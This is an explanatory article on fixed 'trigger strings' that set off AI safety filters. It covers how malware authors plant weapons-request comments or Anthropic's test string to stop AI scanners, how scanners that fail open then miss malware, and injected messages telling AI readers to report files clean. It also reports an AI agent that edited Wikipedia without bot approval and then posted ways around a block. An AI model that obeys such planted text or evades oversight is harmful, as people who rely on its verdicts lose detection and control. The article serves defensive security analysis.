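# Fixed text that sets off AI safety filters, and its use to escape detection

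## What is a trigger string, and what does it set off?

A trigger string is a fixed piece of text that sets off a language model's safety filter wherever the model reads it. The filter then stops the model's answer, whatever the user asked for. AI companies use these filters to keep their models from helping anyone build a weapon or write malware. In 2026, security researchers found that malware developers had planted trigger strings in their code to stop AI tools from inspecting it.

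One such file appeared on 8 June 2026, when attackers published altered versions of six Python packages for genomics and related research. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) analyzes the JavaScript file in those packages. Lines 1 to 99 are a comment containing requests for instructions on biological and nuclear weapons, and the malware is on line 101. A computer running the file skips the comment, but a language model reads it like any other text. Suppose a company uses an AI scanner to check every package before anyone installs it. The scanner sends the file to the model, the weapons text sets off the filter, and the model's answer stops before it identifies the malware.

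### How the text reaches the filter

The scanner is a downstream system, meaning software that relies on a model's answer. Automated code reviewers are another example, and so are AI agents, which act on what the model writes. Such a system has to give the model both its own instructions and the material to be examined. In scanners, according to *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026), the developer usually writes a few lines telling the model that it is a malware analyst and should judge the file that follows, and the software pastes the file in right after them. The model receives one run of text, with no dependable way to tell where the developer's instructions end and the suspect file starts.

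Prompt injection exploits this. It is text, in the material a model is given to read, that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting tool. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so, although it was only supposed to score the CV.

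Security people often liken this to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection can be fully prevented: a database engine can keep commands and data separate, so that nothing a visitor types runs as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, whether the developer or an attacker wrote it. Developers can train a model to favour their own instructions, or mark off the pasted material, but these measures only make the attack harder and don't guarantee that it will fail.

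ESET, a security company that found a nuclear-weapon request in a script aimed at a target in Ukraine, calls the trick a very simple attempt at prompt injection. That description is right when the model mistakes the planted request for a real one and declines it, because data has acted as an instruction. It is a little less accurate when a separate filter fires, because the filter scores the text sent to the model no matter who wrote it. Such a filter can fire even if the model separates instructions from data perfectly. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* warns users of two Claude models that the checks cover files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

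### Four ways to stop an answer

People commonly use "guardrail" for any safeguard that limits what a model will answer, including trained refusal. Cohen uses it only for layers outside the model, as does *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025). The broad usage causes trouble because an answer can stop at four different points, and a trigger string does not affect them all in the same way.

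The earliest stage is input validation. Before the model runs, the vendor's interface checks whether the request is acceptable as input and, if it isn't, returns an error code to the calling software. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists this as one of three current kinds of refusal, along with stops by a classifier and refusals that the model writes.

A safety classifier is a separate model or rule that reads what goes into the main model, or what comes out of it, and can stop the answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe an Anthropic design with one at each end. They wrote out in plain language which subjects were permitted and which were restricted, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained two classifiers on the result. The input classifier scores the prompt. The output classifier works while the answer is streaming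 to the user. After each token it estimates

$$p(y = 1 \mid t_1, \dots, t_k),$$

the probability that the whole answer will count as harmful, given its first *k* tokens. Once the estimate passes a set threshold, the stream ends.

In this arrangement, the output classifier never sees the question, so it can misjudge an answer that only makes sense alongside it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a single classifier that reads the prompt first and then judges the answer in that context as it is written. So when someone has a model scan a hostile file, the planted comment presumably remains part of the classifier's input until the answer is finished. To save money, the system also screens every exchange with a cheap classifier, which passes suspicious ones (about a tenth of traffic in one version) to a stronger classifier. OpenAI has described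 a similar system for biological misuse. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware, a fast classifier identifies the topic and a reasoning model then decides whether to show the response, with user messages, tool calls and final output all in scope.

The last of the four is a model refusal, which the main model writes itself because it was trained to decline certain requests. It arrives as ordinary prose, while a classifier stop on Anthropic's interface is labeled as a refusal, usually with the policy area attached.

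Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave several models a sample from the worm that Raj had analysed. In the blocked cases, the model correctly identified the suspicious code, the obfuscation and even the planted text as its response formed on screen, but the guardrail then replaced the response with a flat refusal. The difference between a model refusal and a classifier stop explains this result, the oddest in Cohen's tests. Google's Gemini caught the malware when Cohen used it as a chatbot, but a guardrail blocked the response when he sent the file through the programming interface.

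The main model assesses whether the file is dangerous, while the classifier scores whether the exchange touches a forbidden subject. Any exchange about this file does, so a correct diagnosis doesn't improve the score. It might even make the score worse, since a thorough report would describe the weapons text and explain how the malware works. Developers can't safely use the part of the response that got through, either. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells them to treat partial output as incomplete and discard it.

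However, Anthropic lists malware development among the subjects its classifiers cover, and acknowledges that benign cybersecurity work can set them off. Cohen used the same file every time, comment included, so his test cannot separate the effect of the comment from that of the malware.

Model refusals seem to follow a different pattern. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on untangling obfuscated code, some of which contained planted distractions. Inert text, including weapons material, had no effect. In all seven tests, the model labelled it dead code or prompt injection and continued the task. Readable functions built like real malware drew a refusal in all three runs. These are tiny samples on one task, and Cohen's setup was different, so the two results do not strictly conflict. They suggest that planted weapons text works mostly on the classifier,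 and that a capable model without one tends to identify the text correctly.

### Three kinds of trigger string

A published test string is a trigger string that a vendor reserves and documents so that developers can test how their software handles a refusal. Anthropic offered one in its documentation in September 2025. Policy-triggering text is ordinary language on a forbidden subject, placed where a model will read it so that the filter fires. The name follows a phrase from the security company Socket, which Schneier (2026) quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*. The weapons comments in malware are all policy-triggering text.

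An optimised trigger is a short, often meaningless string, found by automated search, that sets off a classifier. Zhang and colleagues found triggers of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier anyone can download, block over 97% of user requests.

| Kind | Who creates it | How predictable it is | How visible it is to a human | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published test string | The vendor | Very, on the models it covers, since firing is its purpose | Obvious to anyone who looks at the text | The vendor, by retiring it |
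| Policy-triggering text | Anyone who can write a paragraph | Varies with the model, the product and the date | Obvious: plain sentences about weapons | Nobody outright; the vendor can only make the filter more discerning |
| Optimised trigger | Someone with search software and a classifier to try it on | High on the classifier used in the search, uncertain elsewhere | Low: it can pass for a typing error or stray data | The vendor, by retraining, though a new search may find another |

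A trigger string can often sit in plain view, even in a comment that any person would find absurd, because nobody opens most of the files that an automated scanner checks. Zhang and colleagues cared about stealth because they were considering a different victim, a user who might well read the saved prompt template that an attacker has tampered with.

The table doesn't show whether the filter has made a mistake. For a safety filter, a false positive means firing on harmless use, whereas for a malware scanner it means reporting a clean file as malicious. With an optimised trigger, the classifier is wrong about the text, which contains no harmful request. With policy-triggering text, the classifier correctly detects a request for a weapon, but it is wrong about the situation because the person running the scanner doesn't want one. A published test string involves no classification error, because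 it is a switch meant for developers that someone else is using.

### No verdict, a false clean verdict, and a jailbreak

Before malware authors used comments about weapons to set off AI safety filters, they wrote comments that tried to persuade an AI not to analyse the file. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces this method to FRUITSHELL, a small program that gives an attacker remote control of a machine. In two comment lines at the top, its author tells any AI that the file only generates prime numbers and does not need analysis, though it contains no code for prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman's team at Cisco Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine more scripts from at least four unrelated authors.

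That attack aims to make the model report that a malicious file is clean. The attacker must defeat the model's judgement by getting it to read the file and accept a false story about it. This can still work. *ALIBI* (2026) records a high rate of benign verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro on real malware, even though frontier models routinely reject blunt injected commands. But vendors are working hard to improve the judgement that the attacker has to defeat.

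An attacker uses a trigger string to stop the model from giving a verdict. The attacker does not need to mislead the model, so a more capable model offers no protection if the filter cuts it off. A missing verdict is less useful to the attacker than a false clean one, which gets the malware through any system that trusts the model. A missing verdict helps only if the downstream system treats it as a pass.

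Jailbreaks are the attack that vendors built these filters to withstand. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should have blocked. The jailbreaker is normally the user, and wants the answer. With a trigger string the user wants the answer and somebody else, who has got text into the material, wants to prevent it. Zhang and colleagues put the relation in terms of the filter's two possible errors: jailbreaks exploit its misses, and triggers exploit its false alarms. Write *f* for the classifier, with *f* = 1 when it blocks and *f* = 0 when it lets a request through. A jailbreak rewords a harmful request until *f* = 0. A trigger *s* does the reverse to a harmless request *m*:

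$$f(m) = 0, \qquad f(m \oplus s) = 1,$$

where ⊕ stands for putting the two texts together. The ideal trigger, from the attacker's side, does this for every harmless *m*.

Researchers have put far more effort into studying what the filters miss than into studying false alarms. Sharma and colleagues had people spend an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get forbidden answers past an early version of their classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues added over 1,700 hours on the newer ones. For false alarms, both teams report refusal rates on everyday traffic. The older system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, while the newer one flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000. That is an improvement for ordinary users, but these figures don't measure how often the filter fires when someone is trying to set it off.

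## Why did Anthropic publish a string that stops Claude, and what became of it?

Anthropic published its test string so that developers could trigger a refusal whenever they needed one. In January 2026, security researchers pointed out that anyone could plant the string where Claude, Anthropic's language model, would read it. Bloggers, programmers and a Wikipedia editor soon did so. By May the string had stopped working.

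### A refusal on demand

Since the Claude 4 models of 2025, Anthropic's classifiers have been able to stop an answer partway through streaming, when the user may already have seen half a sentence. The sample refusal in Anthropic's 2025 documentation breaks off after "Hello..". The interface sent no message for the user, so developers had to write their own. Customers also paid for the words Claude had produced before the stop.

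The app then had to remove or change the refused turn before the conversation could continue. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so a chat app sends the earlier conversation with each new question. If the refused turn stayed in, Claude would refuse the next question too, even if it was harmless.

Developers need to test the code that handles all this. Without a test string, they would have had to write a request for something like weapons instructions and hope that the classifier caught it. Such a request would also be unreliable in automated tests, which need the same result every time, because Anthropic keeps retraining the classifier. Anthropic's page offered a string to use as a prompt instead, consisting of a label in capital letters and 64 random-looking characters. Nobody would type it by accident, and it asks for nothing harmful. In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*,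 a guide for security testers, Nick Frichette calls it "a great QA tool" that let developers check how their code handled partial output, missing refusal text and the clean-up of stored data.

But Claude also stopped when the string appeared in a file or web page that someone else had written. If the string had worked only as a whole prompt, it would still have served its documented purpose, and other people would have had little use for it.

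Anthropic also published a second test string, for a different feature. Some Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a documentation page from mid-2025, explains that safety systems occasionally flagged part of this reasoning. Anthropic's interface then returned the flagged part as an encrypted block called redacted thinking. A developer's app had to send the block back unaltered so that Claude could continue from it. The second string let developers produce such a block for testing.

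The string seems to have worked poorly on newer models. Frichette tried it on several and could not reliably get the documented result. LangChain, a popular library for building software on language models, has a test called *test_redacted_thinking()* that sends the string to the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to a comment in the code, with Sonnet 4.5 either the model isn't returning redacted blocks, in which case the string would have nothing to trigger, or the string is broken.

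### The string as a weapon

Frichette credits the original post about the refusal string to Austin Parker. Lizzie Moratti, who posts as morattisec, spread the news further in January 2026. She reported that Claude seemed to stop when a user just linked Anthropic's documentation page and asked what it was. A developer who asked Claude for help using that page to write refusal-handling code would presumably have received a refusal.

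When Moratti questioned Claude about such strings, it stopped opening web addresses. She guessed, from her own chats alone, that this was a safeguard against people hunting for undocumented strings. She also predicted that people would put the string in malicious programs to prevent analysis, and Frichette's page now links to a report of malware that used the technique. She expected people to use the string against scrapers too, which are tools that collect web pages automatically, if those scrapers passed the pages to Claude.

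Frichette described how an attack would work. The attacker needs no access to Claude or to the victim's account, only a way to get text into something Claude will read. The attacker could enter the string in a form whose contents an app pastes into its prompt, or put it in documents, support tickets or wiki pages that the app searches to answer questions. Logs and error reports can also carry the string if a tool passes them to the model word for word. In a group chat, any participant can type it.

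If someone posts the string in a shared conversation, the app resends it in the chat history with every later question, and Claude refuses them all. One person can therefore end the conversation for everyone in it. Frichette calls the failure "sticky" because it lasts until the app drops the message or an operator finds and removes it.

An attacker might also want to stop Claude in their own sessions. Frichette gives the example of a service with many customers, where an automated compliance system checks what each customer does. A customer can interrupt the check by planting the string in their own material. Lukasz Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes a similar case, in which a company submits a design document or source code for automated assessment and the model chooses which checks to run. If the string is in a footer or a comment, the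 model stops before choosing any, so the system runs no checks and collects no evidence.

The string could also reveal which company's model a product used. Many businesses put a chatbot on their website without saying which model runs it. If the chatbot stopped on receiving a string that only Claude reacted to, the model was almost certainly Claude, and an attacker could prepare other attacks tailored to Claude. An ordinary reply was less informative, since it might come from another vendor's model or from an app that had filtered the string out.

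Frichette described all of this as a risk that arises when developers feed Claude untrusted text without safeguards, rather than a vulnerability in Claude itself.

### Keeping Claude out of websites and code

Some people wanted to use the string defensively. The programmer who blogs as Aphyr added it to every page of the blog after receiving a lot of spam from language models. When a user asked Claude about a page that contained the string, the chat paused with a notice that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged the conversation.

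Aphyr found that Claude often reported downloading a page when it was reading a stored copy shared with other users. A newly added string had no effect until that copy was renewed, which Aphyr expected to take a few days. Claude also ignored the string in a page's headers and in ordinary paragraphs, and reacted only where the page marked it as computer code. Aphyr offered no reason for this, but the software that converts web pages into plain text for Claude may have altered the punctuation in ordinary paragraphs and left code unchanged.

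Even when the method worked, it could affect only spammers who used Claude and had it read the blog first. A commenter objected that Aphyr had given the trick away and that someone would now write a tool to strip the string out. Aphyr replied that anyone who wanted to keep the string secret should ask Anthropic to remove it from the documentation.

Programmers who didn't want AI tools working on their projects also adopted the test string. *no-agents.md* (2025) supplies a ready-made notice telling AI coding agents that they are unwelcome. The notice goes in AGENTS.md, a file where agents conventionally look for instructions from a project's owners, and it works only if the agents comply. On 25 January 2026, *no-agents.md* added an optional file for Claude that contained the test string. The file is called CLAUDE.md, the name that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, looks for when it checks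 for instructions.

The notice jokingly asks the reader to count the letter R in the string and then sleep for that many centuries. While the string was active, reading the file was enough to stop Claude, whether or not it followed those instructions. The project's introduction acknowledges that its notices are not airtight and adds, "It also feels good."

The notice also affected people who used Claude privately to understand the code, not just those who sent unwanted AI-written changes. In a discussion on Hacker News around the start of May 2026, one commenter argued that sabotaging everybody who wants to adapt a project goes against the spirit of open source, even if its owners don't want AI-assisted contributions. Another thought that people deserve what they get if they use AI on a project whose owners have asked them not to.

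### The Wikipedia talk page

The best-documented use of the string against a working agent took place on Wikipedia in March 2026. An AI agent was writing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting through an account called TomWikiAssist. It used Claude and NanoClaw, a program that let it work on a schedule without a person present. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an outside report on the incident, identifies the program as OpenClaw, but the agent's own posts and the later repair both point to NanoClaw.

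On 6 March, volunteers who review new articles flagged one of the account's pages as AI-written. The agent confirmed that it was an AI. According to the Wikipedian, an editor then posted the test string and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account, which the agent had been running without the approval Wikipedia requires for bots.

The agent, TomWikiAssist, gives its version of events in a blog post, *The Refusal String Attack*. Someone had posted the string on the account's talk page, a public page where editors leave messages, with a comment that it was "time to test the claude killswitch". Each time the agent fetched that page on its schedule, its session ended.

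Finding the cause took twelve hours. The session produced no error message, so it looked like a timeout, a rate limit or an ordinary bug. The logs did show usage policy violations, but these made it seem that the agent had been doing something wrong, so the first attempted fix was to remove Wikipedia from its list of tasks. The sessions kept failing, which made the search harder. Earlier runs had left the string in the agent's saved context, so the agent presumably kept reading it without visiting Wikipedia. This is the persistent failure that Frichette described. The agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, ended it by clearing the saved context and adding code to replace the string before it reached Claude.

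Less than a week after the block, the editor who imposed it asked what the agent was for, and the agent answered at length the next day. Someone posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. The Wikipedian reports that an editor searched the software's public change history and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. The agent then posted a complaint describing the string as "targeted interference" with a contributor, and lost its access to the talk page.

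Some accounts leave out the successful attempt. In *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) wrote on 12 March that an editor had posted the string twice and that it doesn't affect the agent's responses. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that the killswitch didn't work. The Wikipedian's version is more convincing because it agrees with the agent's own technical post about the outage. However, that post is the only source for the twelve-hour figure, and the agent's writing wasn't wholly independent of its operator. In an interview relayed by Gizmodo, Jacobs objected to the editors' use of the string and said that he "might have suggested" the agent write about its experience.

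The workaround spread quickly. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) describes a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which the agent offered ways around the string. On 13 March, the agent's GitHub account, clawtom (2026), proposed a filter for all NanoClaw users in *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook*. The filter would remove the string from web pages and search results before they reached the model.

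A reviewer noticed that the filter, as first submitted, returned the cleaned text under the wrong field names, so NanoClaw would discard that text and pass the original to Claude. According to the proposal, "the sanitizer caught it" when the Wikipedia editor tried again, but Jacobs's separate repair to the agent's own installation is the more likely explanation. A corrected version of the filter followed on 14 March.

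OpenClaw, a better-known agent program, also filtered the string. *Pi Agent Runtime*, a guide to its code, shows OpenClaw removing "Anthropic magic strings" from the user's message. That would protect an agent from a hostile person in a chat, but it would not by itself have helped on Wikipedia, where the string arrived in a page the agent had fetched.

### The string stops working

Frichette's page now has "Deprecated" in its title and a warning that, as of May 2026, Anthropic has patched the behaviour. The Hacker News discussion fits that date. One programmer there kept the string in a code repository, with "no clue if this is useful". Another had tried it on Claude Opus 4.7, which repeated the string and carried on with the conversation. The string still stopped an agent on Wikipedia in early March, so Anthropic probably made the change between then and May. However, the Opus test covers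 only one model, and Anthropic may not have changed every model at once.

The discussion had started with a different piece of text that stopped Claude Code. A user put a label from OpenClaw's message format into a project's change history, then greeted Claude Code with "hi". It disconnected at once, and the user's session allowance showed as fully used. Another user was told to buy extra usage, while others could not reproduce the problem. Commenters blamed a crude check meant to charge OpenClaw users separately. If they were right, no safety filter was involved and the label was not strictly a trigger string. But someone almost immediately suggested hiding it in projects to sabotage people who use Claude Code.

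Anthropic's current page on streaming refusals, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 in its example code, no longer contains the test string. The page still tells developers to reset the conversation after a refusal, but it gives no new way to cause one. Developers can simulate a refusal in their own tests, but this checks only how their app responds, not whether Anthropic's service behaves as they expect. Anthropic has not publicly explained the change.

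The string no longer stops Claude, but it still appears in Aphyr's post and on Frichette's page, which he keeps online for "historical and inspiration purposes". A website owner who added it to keep Claude away would get no notice that it had failed, because Claude would read the page normally.

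## How does a refusal turn into a missed detection?

A refusal turns into a missed detection when the customer's own software records the missing answer as a clean result. The vendor's filter stops the analysis without labeling the file safe, and the response usually shows that a filter was triggered. The customer's code then loses that information in two steps.

### One file, six steps

A company might use a Claude-based scanner to check every package before anyone installs it. A package could then arrive with weapons text planted in a comment above its malicious code.

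The scanner unpacks the package and extracts the files it will examine, including their comments. It then builds the prompt by placing each file after the scanner's own instructions. The comment's position makes no difference to a filter that scores the whole input. Cohen thinks attackers put the comment at the top in case the scanner reads the file in order, because it may then stop before reaching any code.

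The third step is the call to the model, and the fourth is the refusal. In Anthropic's sample of a refused response, the list that should hold the answer is empty, and the usage figures show 412 tokens read and none written. The stop reason field contains "refusal", and two other fields give the policy area and a one-sentence explanation.

In the fifth step, the scanner parses the response, which means that it picks out the parts it needs. Here is an invented but unremarkable way to do it:

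```
answer   = the text in the response, or "" if there is none
findings = every line of the answer that reports a problem
verdict  = "suspicious" if there are findings, otherwise "clean"
```

This works as long as Claude answers. After a refusal, the answer is an empty string, which contains no findings, so the verdict is "clean". The scanner then saves that verdict, and the package becomes available to install. The saved entry is identical to the one for a file that Claude read to the end and found harmless.

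An answer that stops partway through can be just as misleading. Cohen notes that the worm's packages keep the real library code in place as cover, so an unfinished answer might have described only that code. When the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, such as "I can't help with this." That text contains no warning about the package either, and a check of the stop reason won't catch it.

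Developers do make this kind of mistake. In *Anthropic Stop Reasons in Production*, Gabriel Anhaia describes a program that logged a polite refusal as a normal answer and showed it to the user. He says most of the response-handling code he has seen handles five different stop reasons the same way.

Until the fifth step, the company could still have recovered, because it had the file and a response marked as a refusal. One extra line of code could have sent the package to a person. The harm the false verdict then does depends on what else checks the package. If the scanner is the only check, the malware gets in. ESET therefore tells businesses to find out where an AI tool sits in their chain of decisions.

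### How vendors signal a refusal

The mistake is in the customer's code, but the vendor's interface can make it more or less likely. Web services attach a status number to every response, where 200 means success and 400 or above means an error. Anthropic sends refusals with status 200, which makes some sense because the service did process the request and reach a decision. But Anthropic warns that monitoring built only on error rates won't show refusals, so an engineer watching a chart of errors would see nothing unusual even if every file in a campaign went unread.

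Large scanning jobs often use batches, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the results later. Anthropic lists a refused item in a batch as "succeeded". A job that retries failed items and accepts the rest would therefore accept every refused file.

Refusals are even harder to detect in Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents. After a refusal, the session goes idle, as it does after any finished turn. The stop reason may be "end_turn", the usual value for a completed answer, and the separate field for refusal details can be empty. Anthropic therefore tells developers to check both fields and treat the turn as refused if either one indicates a refusal.

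Some of Anthropic's sample code would mishandle a refusal. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* tells developers always to check the stop reason, and its main example handles refusals. But another example, which joins long answers that arrive in pieces, continues only if the answer reached its length limit. Otherwise it returns whatever text it has, which is an empty string after an immediate refusal. These examples are short illustrations rather than finished software, but developers copy such code. Checking for an empty answer isn't a reliable substitute for checking the stop reason, because Claude sometimes ends a normal turn without writing anything.

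Refusals persist until the developer resets the conversation. If a scanner examines a package's files one after another in a single conversation, a planted comment in the first file can also stop the analysis of all the others, so the malware can be in a different file from the comment.

OpenAI and Google more often return an error, but on some routes, both return a blocked answer that looks like an ordinary response with something missing.

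| Vendor and situation | What the customer's software receives | Where the reason appears | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, single request | A successful response with an empty or partial answer | Stop reason "refusal" | No findings |
| Anthropic, batch | An item marked "succeeded" | Stop reason inside the item | A completed scan |
| OpenAI, filter stops the answer | A response that may be cut short | Finish reason "content_filter" | A complete answer |
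| OpenAI, model refusal when the customer has asked for a fixed format | A response without the requested data | A separate "refusal" field | An empty report |
| Google's *Safety settings*, Interactions interface | An error with status 400 | An error code such as "safety" | A technical fault, to be skipped |
| Google's *Safety and content filters*, generateContent interface | A response with its content cleared | Finish reason "SAFETY" | No findings |

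An error is harder to overlook than an empty answer, because a program that doesn't handle it will usually crash. But to keep a scanner from crashing partway through thousands of files, developers write code that catches the error and skips the file. If the skipped file can still be installed, the result is the same as with an empty answer.

Error codes can also be ambiguous. In *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a user of OpenAI's forum posted the response to a flagged prompt in August 2025. Its code was "invalid_prompt" and its type was "invalid_request_error", so software that checked only the type would have treated it as a badly formed request. *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026) reports that a service problem at OpenAI raised the rate of the same code for about an hour and a half on 29 July 2026. During that time, the code was an unreliable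 sign of a problem with a file.

Another code, "cyber_policy", can be a response to the customer's overall traffic rather than to the file. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says customers receive it when OpenAI has temporarily suspended their access after too much suspicious traffic. Customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain can also get it for a single suspicious request, sometimes partway through a streamed answer. The suspension may cover a whole organisation unless the customer labels requests by end user. OpenAI has a similar rule for risky biology and chemistry requests to GPT-5, and emails a warning before it ends access.

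Under OpenAI's rules, someone who submitted enough files with planted text might get the scanner's account suspended. If the scanner treats errors as passes, it would then clear every file it received, including those with no planted text. This is an inference from the rules, not a reported attack.

Of the three vendors, Google signals a safety block most clearly. Its Interactions interface has separate codes for safety blocks, malformed requests and overloaded servers, so a developer can handle each differently. After a safety block, Google advises modifying the input and trying again. That suits someone writing a prompt, but a scanner that follows the advice has to alter the file it is supposed to be examining.

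### When the model chooses the checks

A refusal can do more damage if the model also decides which checks to run. In the automated assessment that Olejnik describes, later stages include comparing a submission with company policy and extracting evidence. Each stage is a tool, a program that runs only when the model's output calls for it. Olejnik calls this arrangement the router pattern.

In the simpler scanner, a refusal removes only the model's verdict, and any other checks still run. In the router pattern, a refusal may also prevent the other checks from running. For example, one of the tools might be a conventional scanner that looks for known malicious code and contains no language model. No trigger string could affect that scanner directly, but if the model refuses before calling it, it never runs.

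The controller, meaning the software that runs the tools, can easily miss a refusal. Anthropic's sample code for such a system is a loop that runs any tool the model asks for and sends back the result. If the response has any other stop reason, the loop returns it as the final response. That is correct when the model has finished its work, but the loop returns a refusal the same way. Olejnik warns that the record of the stop "can look like a normal completion" unless the controller treats it as an error.

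An auditor who later opens the record would find no failed checks, just as they would for a flawless submission. A trigger string in a document that the agent opens halfway through would be even harder to notice, because the report would contain real results from the earlier checks.

Olejnik was writing about Anthropic's published test strings, which no longer stop Claude. Policy-triggering text is less predictable, but the controller mishandles the stop in the same way whatever caused it. He advises marking any submission that triggers a refusal "assessment incomplete" and keeping submissions separate, so that one refusal cannot suppress a whole batch.

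### Failing open and failing closed

When a scanner gets no answer, it fails open if it treats the file as having passed, and fails closed if it holds the file back. Failing open is a problem older than language models. OWASP, a foundation that ranks security risks in web software, added a category called "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to its 2025 list, and this category includes failing open, according to Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025*.

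In an invented example, a scanner receives 10,000 files a day, 20 of them malicious, and catches 95% of the malicious files it analyses. If none of the files contains trigger text, it misses one malicious file a day on average.

Now suppose that 10 of the 20 malicious files carry trigger text that works 80% of the time. The model refuses 8 of them and analyses the other 12, of which it misses 5%. If the scanner fails open, all 8 refused files pass as well:

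$$8 + (0.05 \times 12) = 8.6 \text{ missed files a day.}$$

The scanner now catches 57% of the malicious files instead of 95%. The company might not notice, because the scanner still catches 95% of the malicious files it analyses, so a test that leaves out refusals would show no change. Daily detections fall from 19 to about 11, which the company could mistake for a temporary drop in malicious files.

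The number of refusals also gives little warning. Suppose the filter also refuses 0.5% of the 9,980 clean files by accident, or about 50 a day. The attack raises the total from about 50 to 58. Before the attack, all the refused files were clean, so letting them through did no harm and the company had no bad experience to learn from.

If the scanner fails closed, those 58 files go to human reviewers, and the malicious share is

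$$\frac{8}{8 + 49.9} \approx 14\%.$$

Only 0.2% of all files are malicious, so a refused file is about 70 times as likely to be malicious as a file picked at random. Expected misses would fall to 0.6 a day if reviewers caught all 8 malicious files among those refused, or to one a day if they caught 95%, as the scanner does. One a day is the same rate as before the attackers used trigger text.

The example assumes that the filter refuses a malicious file only if it contains trigger text. Real malware may well set off a cybersecurity filter by itself. A scanner that fails open would then miss more than one file a day even before anyone planted trigger text.

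The result also depends heavily on how often the filter refuses clean files. At 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged everyday traffic, reviewers would get 13 files a day, 62% of them malicious. At 5%, they would get about 507, with fewer than 2% malicious. A company that scans a lot of legitimate security tools could have a refusal rate closer to 5%.

Failing closed causes delays. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each file, 58 files a day take nearly ten hours, and programmers have to wait for mostly harmless packages. An 85-minute outage that stopped every request would hold back about 590 more files in this example, and a company that cannot distinguish outages from refusals would send them all to its reviewers.

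For some products, such as a tool that suggests titles for documents, those delays would be worse than an occasional missing answer, so failing open is sensible. Failing open is much harder to justify when the answer determines whether unknown code may run. OpenAI similarly advises customers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to review each action before it happens, and to fail closed when no review is available.

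Attackers can also exploit a scanner that fails closed, although they gain less. Suppose someone uploads 500 harmless files containing the same trigger text. The filter refuses about 400 of them, so the daily queue grows from 58 files to 458 and the malicious share drops below 2%. Reviewing the whole queue would take 76 hours. The company keeps the malware out as long as it holds the files, but it will be under pressure to release them unread.

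## Which attackers have put trigger text in malware?

Security companies have found requests for weapons instructions in malware from two groups of attackers. One group was behind Hades, a wave of poisoned Python packages in June 2026. The other is UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that used such requests against a target in Ukraine. Other malware authors have planted text meant to persuade, confuse or overload an AI scanner. No published report on these cases names a scanner that let malware through because of such text.

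### Asking for a clean verdict

In early June 2025, somebody in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus engines at once. Its author had named it Skynet and included a message telling AI models to forget their instructions, act as a calculator and reply that they had detected no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that when the company's researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, both did not follow the message and continued the analysis.

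Skynet may never have been ready for use. It looked for SSH keys, which give access to other computers, but it printed them on the screen instead of sending them to anyone. Check Point Research thought the program was an experiment or a component of something larger, and only speculated about why the author had added the message. The researchers expected better attempts to follow because of what had happened with sandboxes, the isolated machines on which defenders test suspicious programs. Malware authors had responded to those with hundreds of ways to detect or escape them.

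A malicious package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, carried a similar message. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach*, the package posed as a variant of a popular code-checking plugin, and its message described the code to any AI reader as legitimate and already tested. The text had no function in the program. Koi Security's detection software flagged the message, which helped expose the package.

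### Anthropic's test string and the Shai-Hulud leak

Moratti's prediction that malware authors would adopt Anthropic's published test string came at least partly true in May 2026. A criminal group called TeamPCP had released the source code of its worm, Shai-Hulud, on GitHub. The worm steals the credentials that developers use to publish packages, then publishes malicious versions of those packages to reach more developers.

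OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* describes a GitHub account whose owner had copied the worm's code and proposed a change to make it run on another operating system. The account also contained the test string, next to the copy. OX Security suspected that the owner belonged to TeamPCP, partly because both liked cats, but could not be sure.

Later accounts made stronger claims. Dataminr, a company that monitors online threats, reported on 15 May that TeamPCP itself was putting refusal strings in its repositories to block AI analysis, but gave no example. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), a report on different malware, states that the leaked code contained the string. Only OX Security describes the string's location, on the account beside the worm's code. Whoever put it there wanted to keep Claude Code away, but probably acted too late, since at least one Claude model was ignoring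 the string by about the start of May.

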